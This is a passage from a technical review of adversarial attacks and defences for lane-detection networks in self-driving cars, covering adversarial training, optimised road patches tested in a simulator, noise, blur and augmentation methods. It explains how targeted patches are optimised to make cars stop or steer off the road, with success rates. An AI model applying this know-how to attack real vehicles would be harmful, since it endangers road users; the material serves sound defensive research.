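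Gu and colleagues also found single-step attacks too weak to train segmentation networks well, but the networks Bond and Lingg trained on single-step attacks withstood 20-step attacks. This may be because telling lane lines from background is easier than sorting pixels into many classes. Testing the same lane networks against a stronger attack would show whether the difference is real.

Bond and Lingg also tested the networks at different values of ε, using ten steps of 3ε/20 each, which is enough to reach the bound from the clean image. At values of ε above the one used in training, the network trained without the TRADES penalty held up slightly better than the one trained with it.

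These scores don't measure where a car would go. In *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, Dinashi (2026) attacked a simulated car in which one network detects the lanes and another calculates the steering angle from the camera image and the detected lanes. Faint changes aimed at the steering network quickly caused driving failures, while changes aimed at the lane detector had to be much larger to do comparable harm. Dinashi therefore applied adversarial training to the steering network, and the car drove more safely under attack. Hardening only the lane detector in such a system would leave the more vulnerable steering network exposed.

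### A score based on random noise

An attack as strong as PGD reduces every ordinary network's score to about zero, so it can't be used to compare them. Bond and Lingg proposed a gentler measure, probabilistic local equivalence, which adds random noise to an image and checks how often the output stays about as good. They count a noisy image as equivalent if its SBD is more than 90% of the clean image's. One example image scored 0.674 without noise, so the threshold was 0.607. A noisy copy scoring 0.661 passed, and a noisier one scoring 0.573 failed.

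For each test image they drew 160 noisy copies, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1, or about 13 brightness levels. From the number that passed, they calculated *p*, a lower limit (at 95% confidence) on the true share of equivalent copies. If *p* is above one half, the image receives a radius of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Otherwise its radius is zero. The network's robustness score is the average radius over the test images. The radius carries a guarantee: after any change to the image of total length up to *R*, more than half of the noisy copies would still be equivalent. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

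Both hardened networks did better on this score than the standard one, and the network trained with TRADES did best. But the score is a very weak test of resistance to patches. Even if all 160 copies pass, *p* is about 0.981 and *R* about 0.21. Turning a single pixel from mid-grey to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a length of √3 ≈ 1.7, so the guarantee would not cover that change, let alone a road patch.

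### Why clean accuracy did not fall

Adversarial training on faint changes often lowers clean accuracy, but here the F-measure changed by no more than 0.01 and the SBD rose slightly. Bond and Lingg think this is partly because the network, which contains two copies of ResNet-101, is large relative to the set of 3,082 training images. They write that such a network is likely to underfit, meaning that it fails to learn even the training images well, and that the altered images helped as a form of augmentation. But a large network trained on few images is more likely to overfit, or learn details peculiar to those images, and they themselves report that the SBD began to fall late in training because the networks were overfitting.

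The overfitting half of the explanation is more plausible, since the altered images make it harder to memorise exact pixel values. Bond and Lingg could have tested it by varying the number of images or the size of the network. They could also have trained on images with random noise of the same strength, to see whether the gradient step contributed anything to clean accuracy.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that scarce data cannot fully explain why the lane detector kept its accuracy. Their face-recognition network learned to distinguish ten people using a collection of 3,000 to 5,000 photographs, about as many images as in TuSimple. Adversarial training with a bound of 8 brightness levels lowered its clean accuracy by about 20 percentage points, to below 70%. Face recognition is a different task, and the bound was twice the 4 levels used in the lane experiment. The lane detector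 may have kept its accuracy partly because the changes it trained on were so small.

The gain in SBD, from 0.82 to 0.84 or 0.85, is also too small to rely on. It comes from comparing one selected network per method on 363 images, and another training run might have reversed it. It is safer to conclude that training against very faint changes did no visible harm to this detector on ordinary TuSimple roads.

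### From faint changes to visible patches

A whole-image attack may change every pixel, but each by no more than ε. A patch attack may change only the pixels under the patch, but by much more. For small changes, the increase in the loss is roughly the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its gradient *g<sub>i</sub>*. The largest increases that the two attacks can achieve are then

$$\varepsilon\sum_{\text{all } i}|g_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad c\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patch}}|g_i|,$$

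where *c* is the largest change allowed inside the patch. Suppose ε is 4 brightness levels and *c* is 40. The patch then does as much damage as the whole-image attack if it covers a tenth of the network's total sensitivity, the sum of all |*g<sub>i</sub>*|. A road patch lies directly between the lane lines, where a lane detector is probably most sensitive, so it could easily cover more than that.

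The formula also gives a reason to expect some carry-over to patches, since training that makes the gradients smaller everywhere weakens both attacks. But the approximation holds only near the original image, and a change of 40 levels can create edges and shapes that no training image contained. A network may ignore faint changes to the asphalt and still treat a bright new edge as a lane line.

Raising the bound ε to the strength of a patch does not work. When Wu and colleagues tried a bound of 16 levels, their face-recognition network failed to learn. At 32 levels, their traffic-sign network misclassified more than 90% of clean images, even when they raised the bound in stages.

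They also tested whether resistance to faint changes carried over to attacks on one part of the image. Against optimised patterns on eyeglass frames, which covered 6.5% of the image, the best of the networks trained on faint changes identified fewer than 40% of faces once the attack was strong. On stop signs with optimised stickers, most of these networks did barely better than one without this training, and the best recognised fewer than half under the stronger attacks. Training on rectangles instead brought recognition above 90%. The training on faint changes had worked against faint changes, which the networks resisted much better than stickers or glasses.

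More recent tests on object detectors are less discouraging. In 2025 Li and colleagues also compared training on their mix of patches and faint changes with training on faint changes alone. They optimised a new patch and a new pattern covering most of a person's clothing against each person detector. The table gives average precision under attack.

| Detector | Attack | Ordinary training | Faint changes only | Faint changes and patches |
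|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Patch | 37.3% | 56.1% | 77.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | Clothing | 0.2% | 30.5% | 60.2% |
| FCOS | Patch | 53.9% | 29.9% | 58.0% |
| FCOS | Clothing | 0.0% | 30.1% | 55.1% |
| DN-DETR | Patch | 2.4% | 23.5% | 56.3% |
| DN-DETR | Clothing | 0.3% | 0.0% | 16.8% |

Training on faint changes alone helped in four of the six cases, made no real difference in one, and left FCOS far more vulnerable to patches in the other. How well this training protects against patches evidently depends on the network's design, and lane detectors vary in design at least as much as these three networks. Adding patches to the training gave the best score in all six cases.

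*SABER* (2025) reports a test closer to driving. It used BEVDet, a network that locates vehicles around a car from its cameras, and an object whose shape and colours an algorithm had optimised to confuse the network. The researchers trained BEVDet for two more epochs after replacing a tenth of the training data with images altered by 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. They then placed the object, made against the original network, in the test scenes. Compared with a plain grey object in the same places, it lowered the original network's mean average precision by 51% and the hardened network's by 38%. The training gave modest protection against an object that had not been adapted to the hardened network, though two epochs were hardly a full trial of the method.

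*Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) describes an earlier experiment on TuSimple images, in which training bounds changes to the values at a chosen layer inside the network instead of changes to pixels. The network outputs the centre of the car's own lane at one height in the image, which is close to what is needed for steering. The training method calculates how far this predicted centre could move if each of the internal values shifted by up to κ, and penalises any movement beyond a set tolerance. If the penalty reaches zero, the prediction is guaranteed to stay within the tolerance for every image whose internal values lie within κ of a training image's. That would cover an image with a visible patch only if the patch shifted no internal value by more than κ, which the method does not ensure.

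The newer evidence for lane detectors is indirect. *A multi-dimensional collaborative strategy for Robust lane detection under AI safety consideration*, a 2026 paper from Beihang University, reports 27.3% higher accuracy on CULane than undefended models. The defence combines adversarial training samples with an input filter and extra weight for difficult scenes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training. When Zhang and colleagues trained two lane detectors with PGD, accuracy on roads with shadows, damage and similar visible disturbances rose by less than 1.5%, even though nobody had optimised those disturbances to cause errors.

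## Training on optimised patches

Since training on faint changes gives uncertain protection against patches, a more direct approach is to put optimised patches into the training images. Researchers at Graz University of Technology have tried this on lane detectors. *Highway Hijackers* (Blazevic, Toch and Basic, 2024) first measured how often patches misled four undefended networks in a driving simulator. A 2025 follow-up tested adversarial training and two simpler defences on the same networks. The first study gives detailed figures, but the published abstract of the second reports only which defences worked, not how well.

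### The simulated car

The 2024 study used MetaDrive, an open-source simulator that generates new roads. The four networks were ResNet-50, ERFNet, RESA and SCNN, all pretrained on CULane's photographs of real roads. RESA and SCNN build on ResNet-50 and add layers that combine information from distant parts of the image. All four are segmentation networks, so the Graz results do not cover row-wise, anchor-based or curve-fitting detectors.

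Each simulation step lasts 0.02 seconds, and a car at the target speed of 100 km/h travels about 56 centimetres in that time. The network receives a camera image of 800 by 200 pixels and returns a map for each lane line that shows how likely each pixel is to belong to that line. The software fits a quadratic curve to each line in a bird's-eye view, and a PID controller steers to keep the midpoint between the car's two lines at the centre of the image. If the network finds no lines, the car brakes, and it stops if the network does not find them again.

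### Patches that imitate a false lane map

Blazevic and colleagues made their patches with a modified version of Robust DPatch, an attack that other researchers had developed for object detectors. They gave the attack a target, which was a false probability map with a large offset to the left. The controller responds to this offset by steering right. The attack algorithm changes the patch δ step by step to bring the network's output closer to the target, which means lowering the cross-entropy

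$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(\delta)=-\sum_i\sum_k q_i(k)\,\log p_i(k\mid\delta).$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>*(*k* | δ) is the probability the network gives to class *k* at pixel *i* when the patch is in the image, and *q<sub>i</sub>*(*k*) is the target value. The classes are the background and the individual lane lines. A pixel that the target marks as part of a line adds 4.6 to the loss if the network gives that line a probability of 1%, and 0.1 if it gives it 90%.

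Under the min-max objective, the attack can cause any error that raises the lane loss, while in this version it targets one particular error. A network trained only on such patches would get no training on patches that steer the car left.

The team placed the patches in two ways. In the first, the software made a patch during the drive and pasted it at the same spot near the bottom of every later camera image. A real attacker would need control of the camera feed to do this. In the second, the software drove the road once without an attack and optimised a patch for a single camera frame. It then put a white rectangle on the road, repeated the drive and replaced the rectangle with the patch in every image. The second method is closer to a printed patch because the patch's size and position in the image change as the car approaches.

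The paper lists the patch size as 1 × 1 without a unit. If the unit is metres, the patch's area was less than 1% of that of the dirty road patches in the main OpenPilot tests.

### Success rates and stopped cars

An attack counted as successful if the car left the road, or if the network found fewer than two lane lines in more than half of the last 20 simulation steps (0.4 seconds). The second criterion is much looser than the thresholds of Sato and colleagues, because an attack can meet it while the car is still in the middle of its lane.

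The table gives the success rates and the lateral deviation, which is the largest distance from the lane centre during the drive. The first deviation figure is for drives without an attack and the second is for drives with one. An asterisk means every successful attack ended with the car standing still.

| Network | Patch in camera stream succeeds | Deviation | Patch on road succeeds | Deviation |
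|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.74% | 0.16 → 0.07 m* | 98.33% | 0.20 → 0.00 m* |
| ERFNet | 98.96% | 0.07 → 0.26 m | 20.69% | 0.05 → 2.71 m |
| RESA | 100% | 0.10 → 0.40 m | 66.66% | 0.22 → 1.64 m |
| SCNN | 100% | 0.00 → 0.00 m* | 47.50% | 0.01 → 0.06 m* |

Lateral deviation can make a successful attack look harmless. With ResNet-50 and SCNN, the patch removed so many lane pixels from the output that the software could no longer fit any curves. The car braked while still near the centre of its lane, and its deviation stayed close to zero. ResNet-50 therefore looks like the least vulnerable network when measured by deviation, even though attacks on it had the highest success rate.

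ERFNet and RESA responded more as the attack intended, and road patches steered their cars well off course. In the camera-stream test, nearly every attack succeeded, but the average deviations were only 0.26 metres for ERFNet and 0.40 metres for RESA. Most of those cars cannot have left the road, so most of the attacks must have succeeded because the detectors lost the lane lines.

Tests of a hardened detector should count stops and lane departures separately, because training could replace one failure with the other. For example, ResNet-50 might learn to detect lane lines again despite the patch, but in the wrong place. The car would no longer stop but could drift into the next lane, and the attack might not count as a success as long as the car stayed on the road.

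Blazevic and colleagues argue that road patches were less successful because they were optimised for a single frame and lose their effect as the view changes. This fits the weak results of single-frame patches against OpenPilot. They suspect ERFNet is especially sensitive to where the patch appears in the image, which would explain its drop from 99% to 21%.

Their explanation for ResNet-50, the only network more vulnerable to road patches than to camera-stream patches, is less convincing. They assume that the two tests used different random seeds to generate the roads, but their list of settings gives the same seed for both. The number of iterations may have mattered more, because ResNet-50's road patches were optimised for 500 iterations and its camera-stream patches for only 250. SCNN's road patches also had only 250, so its 47.5% may understate how vulnerable it is compared with the other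 networks.

The team set up 100 scenarios for each test but counted only those that the car completed without an attack, so each percentage is based on fewer drives than it first appears. With at most 100 scenarios, a rate of 98.33% can only mean 59 successes out of 60, which implies that ResNet-50 failed 40 drives with no patch on the road. ERFNet's 20.69% fits 6 out of 29, 12 out of 58 or 18 out of 87. If it was 6 out of 29, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 38%, and a defence would have to lower it a great deal before the change could be distinguished from chance.

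Blazevic and colleagues attribute the failures that occurred without a patch to the networks' training on CULane. Networks trained on photographs sometimes misdetect the simulator's lanes, and the longer drives in the road-patch test created more chances for such errors.

### Adversarial training, noise and blur

The 2024 paper suggested using the simulator to generate images for adversarial training. However, Blazevic and colleagues called the benefit of this method "questionable", partly because of a 2017 paper by Valentina Zantedeschi and colleagues on defending neural networks. Blazevic's team proposed testing Gaussian data augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images, or a method that recognises unusual inputs.

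Blazevic and Toch then worked with Omar Veledar and Georg Macher to test adversarial training, according to the Workshop on Automotive Cyber Security's *Program*. Their paper, *Securing the Lane* (2025), compares adversarial training, Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur on the same four networks in MetaDrive. According to its abstract, adversarial training and Gaussian noise significantly reduced attack success without compromising accuracy, while blur fell short of expectations. The adversarial training result contradicts the previous year's doubts about the method.

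The abstract gives no success rates, scores without an attack or training recipe, either for the four networks together or for each one. It also doesn't specify whether the team added the noise to the training images or to the camera images during driving, or whether the team made new patches against the trained networks. The result is therefore evidence that training on patches can help a lane detector, but it isn't enough to estimate the size of the effect or how well it would hold against a new attack.

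According to *IPG*, the most common method of patch training for object detectors is to paste existing patches at random into the training images. This would be easy in a simulator, which has the exact position of every lane line and can correctly label any number of patched images. Optimising 100 road patches with 500 iterations each takes only 50,000 gradient passes, which is little enough computation to make a new set against each hardened network.

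The 2024 study recorded failures even without a patch, so a developer could check how much of any improvement comes from learning how MetaDrive's roads look. A network that trains on patched MetaDrive images learns this as well as how to cope with patches, and familiarity with the roads alone might improve its driving and make it harder to mislead. To separate the two effects, the developer could train another copy on the same number of simulator images without patches. *IPG* raises a similar issue for object detectors, since a network that copes better with ordinary occlusion may also be harder to attack. Testing with a patch of random noise would show how much of the improvement comes from getting used to a covered piece of road.

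### What noise and blur can do

Gaussian noise in training is much simpler than an attack. The developer adds a random value *n* with standard deviation σ to every pixel, keeps the correct labels and trains as usual, with no extra gradient passes. For weak noise, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{I}+n)\approx\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{I})+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}}{\partial I_i^2}.$$

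The second term is large where the loss curves upwards sharply around the training image, so training on noise favours weights for which small changes to the image make little difference. But random noise rarely comes close to the most harmful change of the same size. Dinashi found that, in a simulated lane-keeping car, optimised changes could increase the steering network's error by orders of magnitude, while random noise of equal strength had a negligible effect. Training on noise exposes the network to few of the errors that an attacker would look for.

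Noise added during driving instead disturbs the patch's pattern before it reaches the network. Sato and colleagues tried this against the dirty road patch and found no useful effect at settings that still allowed normal driving. If the Graz team also added noise during driving, its better result may be due to the patches, because a pattern optimised for one frame probably depends more on exact pixel values than one optimised over a car's whole approach to the patch.

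Blur has a drawback that is easy to calculate. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with σ now measuring the width of the blur. At the centre of a long stripe *w* pixels wide, the share of the original contrast that remains is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{w}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With σ = 4 pixels, a lane line 4 pixels wide keeps only 38% of its contrast, while a shape 40 pixels wide inside a patch keeps practically all of it. Blur strong enough to weaken a patch's large shapes would thus remove the lane lines first. It can still remove fine patterns, so its poor result in Graz suggests that the patches did not depend on fine detail alone, or that the blur was too weak to remove it.

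### A comparison from distance estimation

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, report figures for a similar set of defences on a different task. They attacked Supercombo, the OpenPilot network that detects lane lines and other vehicles, by altering the image of the car ahead to make the network misjudge its distance. They did not measure the effect on lane lines.

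Chen and colleagues used four kinds of alteration. The first was random Gaussian noise. The second, FGSM, takes a single gradient step, and the third, Auto-PGD, takes many steps of varying size. The fourth, CAP-Attack, carries a patch over from one video frame to the next and adjusts it as the car ahead moves. For each attack, the researchers retrained a copy of the network on 9,600 frames altered by that attack. They retrained another copy on a mixture with 2,400 frames from each. They tested the copies trained on a single attack only on the other attacks. The table shows the average error in metres when the car ahead was within 20 metres.

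| Frames used in retraining | FGSM | Auto-PGD | CAP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 18.34 | 34.45 | 29.62 |
| Gaussian noise | 4.21 | 7.43 | 5.90 |
| FGSM | – | 16.83 | 12.51 |
| Auto-PGD | 2.92 | – | 6.50 |
| CAP-Attack | 3.31 | 7.78 | – |
| Mixture of all four | 4.17 | 5.84 | 4.89 |

Retraining on plain random noise worked almost as well as retraining on the mixture, and better than retraining on single-step attacks. This seems to support the Graz result for noise. But the test was static, using frames from attacks on the original network, so part of the improvement may come simply from the changed weights. The study did not include a copy retrained on unaltered frames, which would have shown how large that part is. Changed weights could also explain part of the Graz results if the team reused its old patches.

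The benefit also shrank with distance. For cars 20 to 40 metres ahead, the average error under Auto-PGD was 8.43 metres before retraining and 6.83 metres after retraining on noise. More seriously, on frames with Gaussian noise, the copy trained on the mixture underestimated the distance to cars 60 to 80 metres ahead by an average of 43.04 metres. The original network had been wrong by only 0.14 metres. A car 70 metres away would appear to be 27 metres away, which could cause needless braking.

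Chen and colleagues conclude that the training improved the network at close range but worsened it at longer distances. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because under the other three attacks the same copy's average error at 60 to 80 metres was below 1.5 metres. The result is still a concern because the study reports no distance errors on unaltered frames after adversarial training, and the noisy frames are the closest substitute, since this noise hardly affected the original network.

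Median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, again helped little, lowering the close-range error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 to 25.57 metres. Random resizing, padding or added noise at run time lowered it to 5.04 metres, but made the network underestimate the distance to cars 60 to 80 metres ahead by more than 21 metres. These filters also took about 20 milliseconds per image, whereas retraining does not slow the network down.

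In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues retrained a stop-sign detector and found that training on a single kind of attack can make a detector more vulnerable to another. Training on 416 images of signs with optimised stickers lowered the detector's average precision under FGSM from 72.65% to 40.78%. Training on the mixture raised it to 88.63%, but lowered the score on signs with stickers from 88.97% to 81.95%. A lane detector trained only on patches could also become more sensitive to other disturbances, so tests of patch training should include other kinds of attack.

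There is still very little direct evidence from lane detectors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers, but its table of adversarial training for vision lists only one study on lane detection, the 2025 Graz study. The table is incomplete because it omits Bond and Lingg's experiment, but that experiment did not use patches.

TU Graz's *Robust Perception at the Edge*, a call for a master's thesis, proposes moving the tests out of the simulator by putting printed patches in front of a small test car with a Raspberry Pi computer. The student would compare driving with and without low-cost defences, recording the attack success rate, the sideways error and the number of handovers per kilometre.

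## Training on synthetic dirt, false markings and occlusions

Adding synthetic dirt, false markings and occlusions to training images takes no extra gradient passes, so the supply of altered images is practically unlimited. What the network learns from these images depends on which lines the label contains.

### What the label contains

When something hides part of a lane line, the hidden part stays in the label and the network has to infer it from the visible part. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2017) labeled CULane this way in *Spatial As Deep*, with annotators drawing lines from context wherever a vehicle covered the paint or wear had removed it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning on Highway Driving* (2015) also kept the labels behind other vehicles, so that the network would learn more than how to detect paint. *LOID* (2024) describes a segmentation network trained on a custom dataset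 with lane markings drawn over the occlusions.

Not every dataset labels hidden lines. According to Pan and colleagues, TuSimple's labels leave out lines that are hidden or worn away. If a developer covered lines in TuSimple images with grey boxes and kept the full labels, the labels would be inconsistent, because lines would continue behind a grey box but stop behind a real car.

When a developer adds synthetic dirt to a training image, the label still marks only the true lane lines. The network has to learn to ignore the asphalt's texture when locating the lane. The developer could generate the stains at random within the dirty road patch's limits on colour and brightness.

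When a false marking is added to a training image, the label omits it, even though it may look like fresh paint. CULane already contains natural examples of unlabeled markings, because Pan and colleagues did not label lanes on the far side of a barrier. False lines are also easy to generate. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* uses curves that start on a real line and veer away from it, though only to train a separate checking network.

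Rendered road images don't need manual annotation, since the software already stores the position of each line. *Deflating Dataset Bias Using Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2020) describes 88,880 daytime highway images made with a game engine, the same number as in CULane's training set. The researchers varied the wear of the markings and the position of the sun, which changed the shadows, and used traffic and bends to hide parts of the lines.

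### One image under three rules

Suppose a camera image is 1,280 pixels wide, and at one height the left lane line is at pixel 420 and the right one at pixel 860. The middle of the lane is then at pixel 640. If the lane is 3.6 metres wide, each pixel at this height covers about 8 millimetres of road.

| Alteration | Label at this height | What the network has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| A grey box covers pixels 800 to 920 | 420 and 860 | Infer the right line from its visible parts |
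| A stain covers pixels 550 to 750 | 420 and 860 | Ignore the texture |
| A pale strip crosses at pixel 700 | 420 and 860 | Reject a mark that resembles a line |

The label is the same in all three cases. If the network mistakes the pale strip for the right-hand line, it puts the middle of the lane at pixel 560, which is 80 pixels (about 0.65 metres) too far left. A car that followed this path would exceed Sato and colleagues' failure threshold for local roads and come close to the one for highways.

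Training on occlusions rewards the network for completing a line from a few fragments, but training on false markings rewards it for rejecting fragments that don't belong to a lane. These aims conflict when the evidence for a line is weak, most of all when a line is worn and can look much like a thin false one.

The correct labels for roadworks can directly contradict those for fake markings. Crews often remove or cover the old lines incompletely, leaving "ghost" markings beside the temporary ones. Suppose a faded line is at pixel 860 and a fresh one is at pixel 780. The correct label is 860 if the fresh line is fake, but 780 if it is a temporary marking in a work zone.

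If the two kinds of image look alike, more training can't resolve the conflict. Let *q* be the share of such images whose label is the faded line, and *p* the probability that the network gives to that line. The average cross-entropy loss is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at *p* = *q*. With *q* = 0.7, the network settles on a probability of 70% for the faded line every time and is wrong in the work zones. A network that predicts a position and trains on squared error does something stranger. It settles on the average, 0.7 × 860 + 0.3 × 780 = 836, where there is no line at all.

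The network therefore needs other cues, such as cones, signs or the colour of the paint. Ontario and several European countries use orange or yellow for temporary lines, and in some places these override the old markings. But an attacker could imitate the colour, so a detector trained to follow orange lines would also follow fake orange lines.

### Random shadows, glare and boxes

*Dynamic Data Augmentation Based on Imitating Real Scene for Lane Line Detection* (2023) tests three random alterations on CULane:

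- For a shadow, the software picks a point near the side of the road, draws an irregular polygon from it and darkens the area with translucent black.
- For glare, it draws an ellipse near the far end of the road and brightens each pixel by *s*(1 − *d*/*r*), where *d* is the distance from the centre, *r* the ellipse's longer axis and *s* a random strength between 250 and 350. It caps the result at 255, the brightest possible value, and blends it into the image.
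- For a vehicle, it covers part of the road with a rectangle whose size depends on the distance and whose colours come from real vehicles.

The software applies these to an image with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If the three draws are independent, about a third of the images (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8) stay unaltered in each epoch.

CULane's F1 score is computed by drawing the detected and true lines 30 pixels wide. A detection counts as correct if the overlap is more than half of the area the two lines cover together. If both lines are vertical, the detected line can be just under 10 pixels off. The table gives the F1 scores for a network built on ResNet-18.

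| Test images | Ordinary training | With all three alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| Crowded | 74.7% | 74.8% |
| Shadow | 71.8% | 73.4% |
| Dazzle | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| Curve | 60.8% | 62.2% |
| No line | 50.9% | 49.5% |
| All | 76.0% | 76.5% |

The score on crowded roads barely changed, although the rectangles should have helped most there. Shadows and glare, each tested alone, also did not help most in the conditions they imitated. Shadows raised the score by only 0.1 points on shadowed roads but by 1.0 on night roads. Glare added 0.2 points on dazzling roads and 2.9 on curves. The alterations may have worked mainly by making the training images more varied, and some of these differences are probably due to chance.

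The score fell by 1.4 points on roads without visible paint, where the network most needs to infer lines. The researchers attribute the drop to incomplete labels and show examples in which the network correctly found lines that the annotators had missed. At crossroads, where every detection counts as false, the number of detections fell from 1,568 to 1,350 after training on hidden lines.

### Cutout, copy-paste, colour shifts and MixUp

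Four widely used augmentations come from other vision tasks, and lane lines complicate all of them.

Cutout blanks out a random part of the image, usually with a uniform fill. The blank area simulates an occlusion if it covers a lane line and the label stays the same, or crudely simulates dirt if it falls on bare asphalt.

Copy-paste augmentation moves an object from one image to another. The object's label usually moves with it, so a pasted lane line would count as real. Without the label, the same pixels would become a false marking. A developer has to choose whether to keep the label, because the pasted line may cross the real lane at an angle that no road would have.

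Colour shifts change the hue, saturation and brightness of the whole image and leave the label unchanged. They help the network handle different cameras and lighting, but a large shift in hue would train it to ignore the colour that distinguishes temporary lines from old ones.

MixUp blends two whole images, **I**<sub>a</sub> and **I**<sub>b</sub>, in the proportion λ to 1 − λ. In image classification it blends the labels too. Lane positions can't be blended this way, since a line at pixel 400 and another at pixel 600 would average to a line at pixel 500. One solution is to keep both labels and blend the losses:

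$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathbf{I}}),\mathbf{loc}_a\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathbf{I}}),\mathbf{loc}_b\big),\qquad \tilde{\mathbf{I}}=\lambda\mathbf{I}_a+(1-\lambda)\mathbf{I}_b.$$

With λ = 0.7, the lines of the second image appear at 30% strength and contribute 30% of the loss, so the network learns to treat a faint line as partly real. That may help with worn paint, but training on pale false strips has the opposite aim.

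### Attention area mixing

The methods so far choose the place and look of an alteration blindly. Attention area mixing, or AAM, uses the network's own mistakes to choose what to paste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LanEvil*, proposed it together with a test set of misleading road scenes. The 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, called LanEvil++, extends both, and its improved method is AAM++. The steps are:

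1. Find the hard examples, which are images on which the network's accuracy is below the average for the dataset.
2. Calculate an attention map *M* for each. It uses the gradients of the lane loss to estimate how much each part of the image influenced the network.
3. Blur the map slightly, giving *M*′, so that scattered pixels merge into regions.
4. Mark pixels with *M*′ above 0.6 as high attention and those with *M*′ of 0.4 or less as low attention. Discard regions that are too small.
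5. Compare each remaining region with the true lane lines. If they hardly overlap, cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the region and add it to a store.
6. For each training image, draw a random rectangle from the store and blend it in at a mixing ratio of 0.5. High-attention pieces go where attention is low, and low-attention pieces go where it is high.

A high-attention piece that overlaps no lane line shows something that distracted the network, such as a bright kerb. It acts as a false marking or as dirt, depending on its shape, when pasted into another image whose label stays the same. The 2024 version used only pieces of this kind.

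The low-attention pieces are harder to interpret. By the paper's formula, they also hardly overlap a true line, so most of them should be plain road or scenery that the network was right to ignore. Blending such a piece into a high-attention area, which often contains a lane line, would partly hide the line. AAM++ would then train the network on both distractions and occlusions. This is an inference from the formulas, since the paper describes the aim only as reducing bias and resisting distraction.

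AAM++ falls between ordinary augmentation and adversarial training. It looks for things that already mislead the network but doesn't change their pixels to make them more misleading. Its store therefore contains only distractions that occur in the images, and an attacker can design others.

### The training comparison on LanEvil++

The LanEvil++ images come from CARLA, a driving simulator. The training set has 40,000 images of ordinary roads. The test set has 50,292 images, which show scenes both undisturbed and with one of 14 disturbances. These include cracks, line-shaped road repairs, tyre marks, vehicles, reflections and the shadows of fences and wires. Sunlight passing through a railing can cast bright stripes that resemble lane lines in shape and colour. The correct answer is always the position of the real lines.

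With ordinary training, the disturbances lowered the accuracy of seven networks by 5.27 percentage points on average. Shadows lowered it by 7.20 points and road damage by 2.59. At the highest severity, the average drop was 19.07 points. The drops may be larger on real roads. When Zhang and colleagues tested a LaneATT network on 1,400 photographs of such disturbances in 2024, accuracy fell by 13.55 points with shadows and 7.48 with road damage.

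Zhang and colleagues compared the training methods on two networks, LaneATT and UltraFast (which they call UFLD). The table shows the change in accuracy on disturbed roads relative to ordinary training, averaged over both networks.

| Training method | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, cutout, copy-paste, colour shifts and MixUp | below +1.5 points each, +1.24 on average |
| AAM (2024 version) | +3.76 points |
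| AAM++ | +4.23 points |

The figure for PGD is doubtful. The 2026 paper includes it among the methods with small gains, but the 2024 paper reports that it lowered accuracy by 1.45 points. Both papers give an average gain of 1.24 points for the competing methods, so the later one probably reuses the earlier results. If that average included PGD's loss, the other four methods would have gained 1.91 points on average, which contradicts the statement that gains were typically below 1.5. The average most likely leaves PGD out. If so, adversarial training on faint changes made these detectors slightly worse at handling visible disturbances.

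LaneATT had lost 5.32 points to the disturbances and UFLD 4.44, an average of 4.88, so the 4.23-point gain from AAM++ could make up for most of the loss. However, the comparison breaks down the results only by type of disturbance, so it doesn't show whether AAM++ also improves detection on undisturbed roads. If it does, part of the gain has nothing to do with resistance. The result would also mean much less if any of the hard examples, which the paper defines by the average accuracy of "the dataset", came from the test scenes.

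AAM++ improved on AAM by 0.47 points, which is too little to establish that the low-attention pieces help. In a separate check on LaneATT, changing the thresholds or the mixing ratio moved accuracy by about 0.6 points, more than the improvement from AAM to AAM++.

Zhang and colleagues also tested snow, blur, noise and image compression. LaneATT trained with AAM++ kept an accuracy of 74 to 88%, and it beat the other methods by 1 to 2 points on several of these disturbances. The benefit of the training therefore extended beyond particular shadows and cracks.

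None of this measures resistance to an attack, because the cracks, shadows and reflections were designed to look natural and no algorithm adjusted them to the network under test. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude specially designed attacks such as the dirty road patch. A detector could handle every scene in the benchmark and still fail on a patch optimized using the detector's own gradients.

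In the driving tests, a small robot car using LaneATT completed 32 of 40 runs on a model road without disturbances and 9 of 40 with them. The paper reports no such runs for a network trained with AAM++, so it is unknown whether a gain of about four points in accuracy would have kept the car on the road.

### Generated images for a new camera position

Training images can also come from a generative model. *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection* (Lian, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) adapts 2,200 forward-facing images from CULane for detecting lines from a camera on a car's door that points towards the wheels. The team cropped and warped the images to imitate the new view and applied the same warp to the labels. An inpainting model, which fills a masked area with plausible content, then replaced the bonnet of the recording car with road. The team then pasted in the body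 of the car that carried the door camera.

They tested the networks on 1,081 images from a single daytime route.

| Network | Training images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | Original CULane | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| SCNN | Cropped CULane and generated | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| SCNN | Generated only | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| UFLDv2 | Original CULane | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| UFLDv2 | Cropped CULane | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
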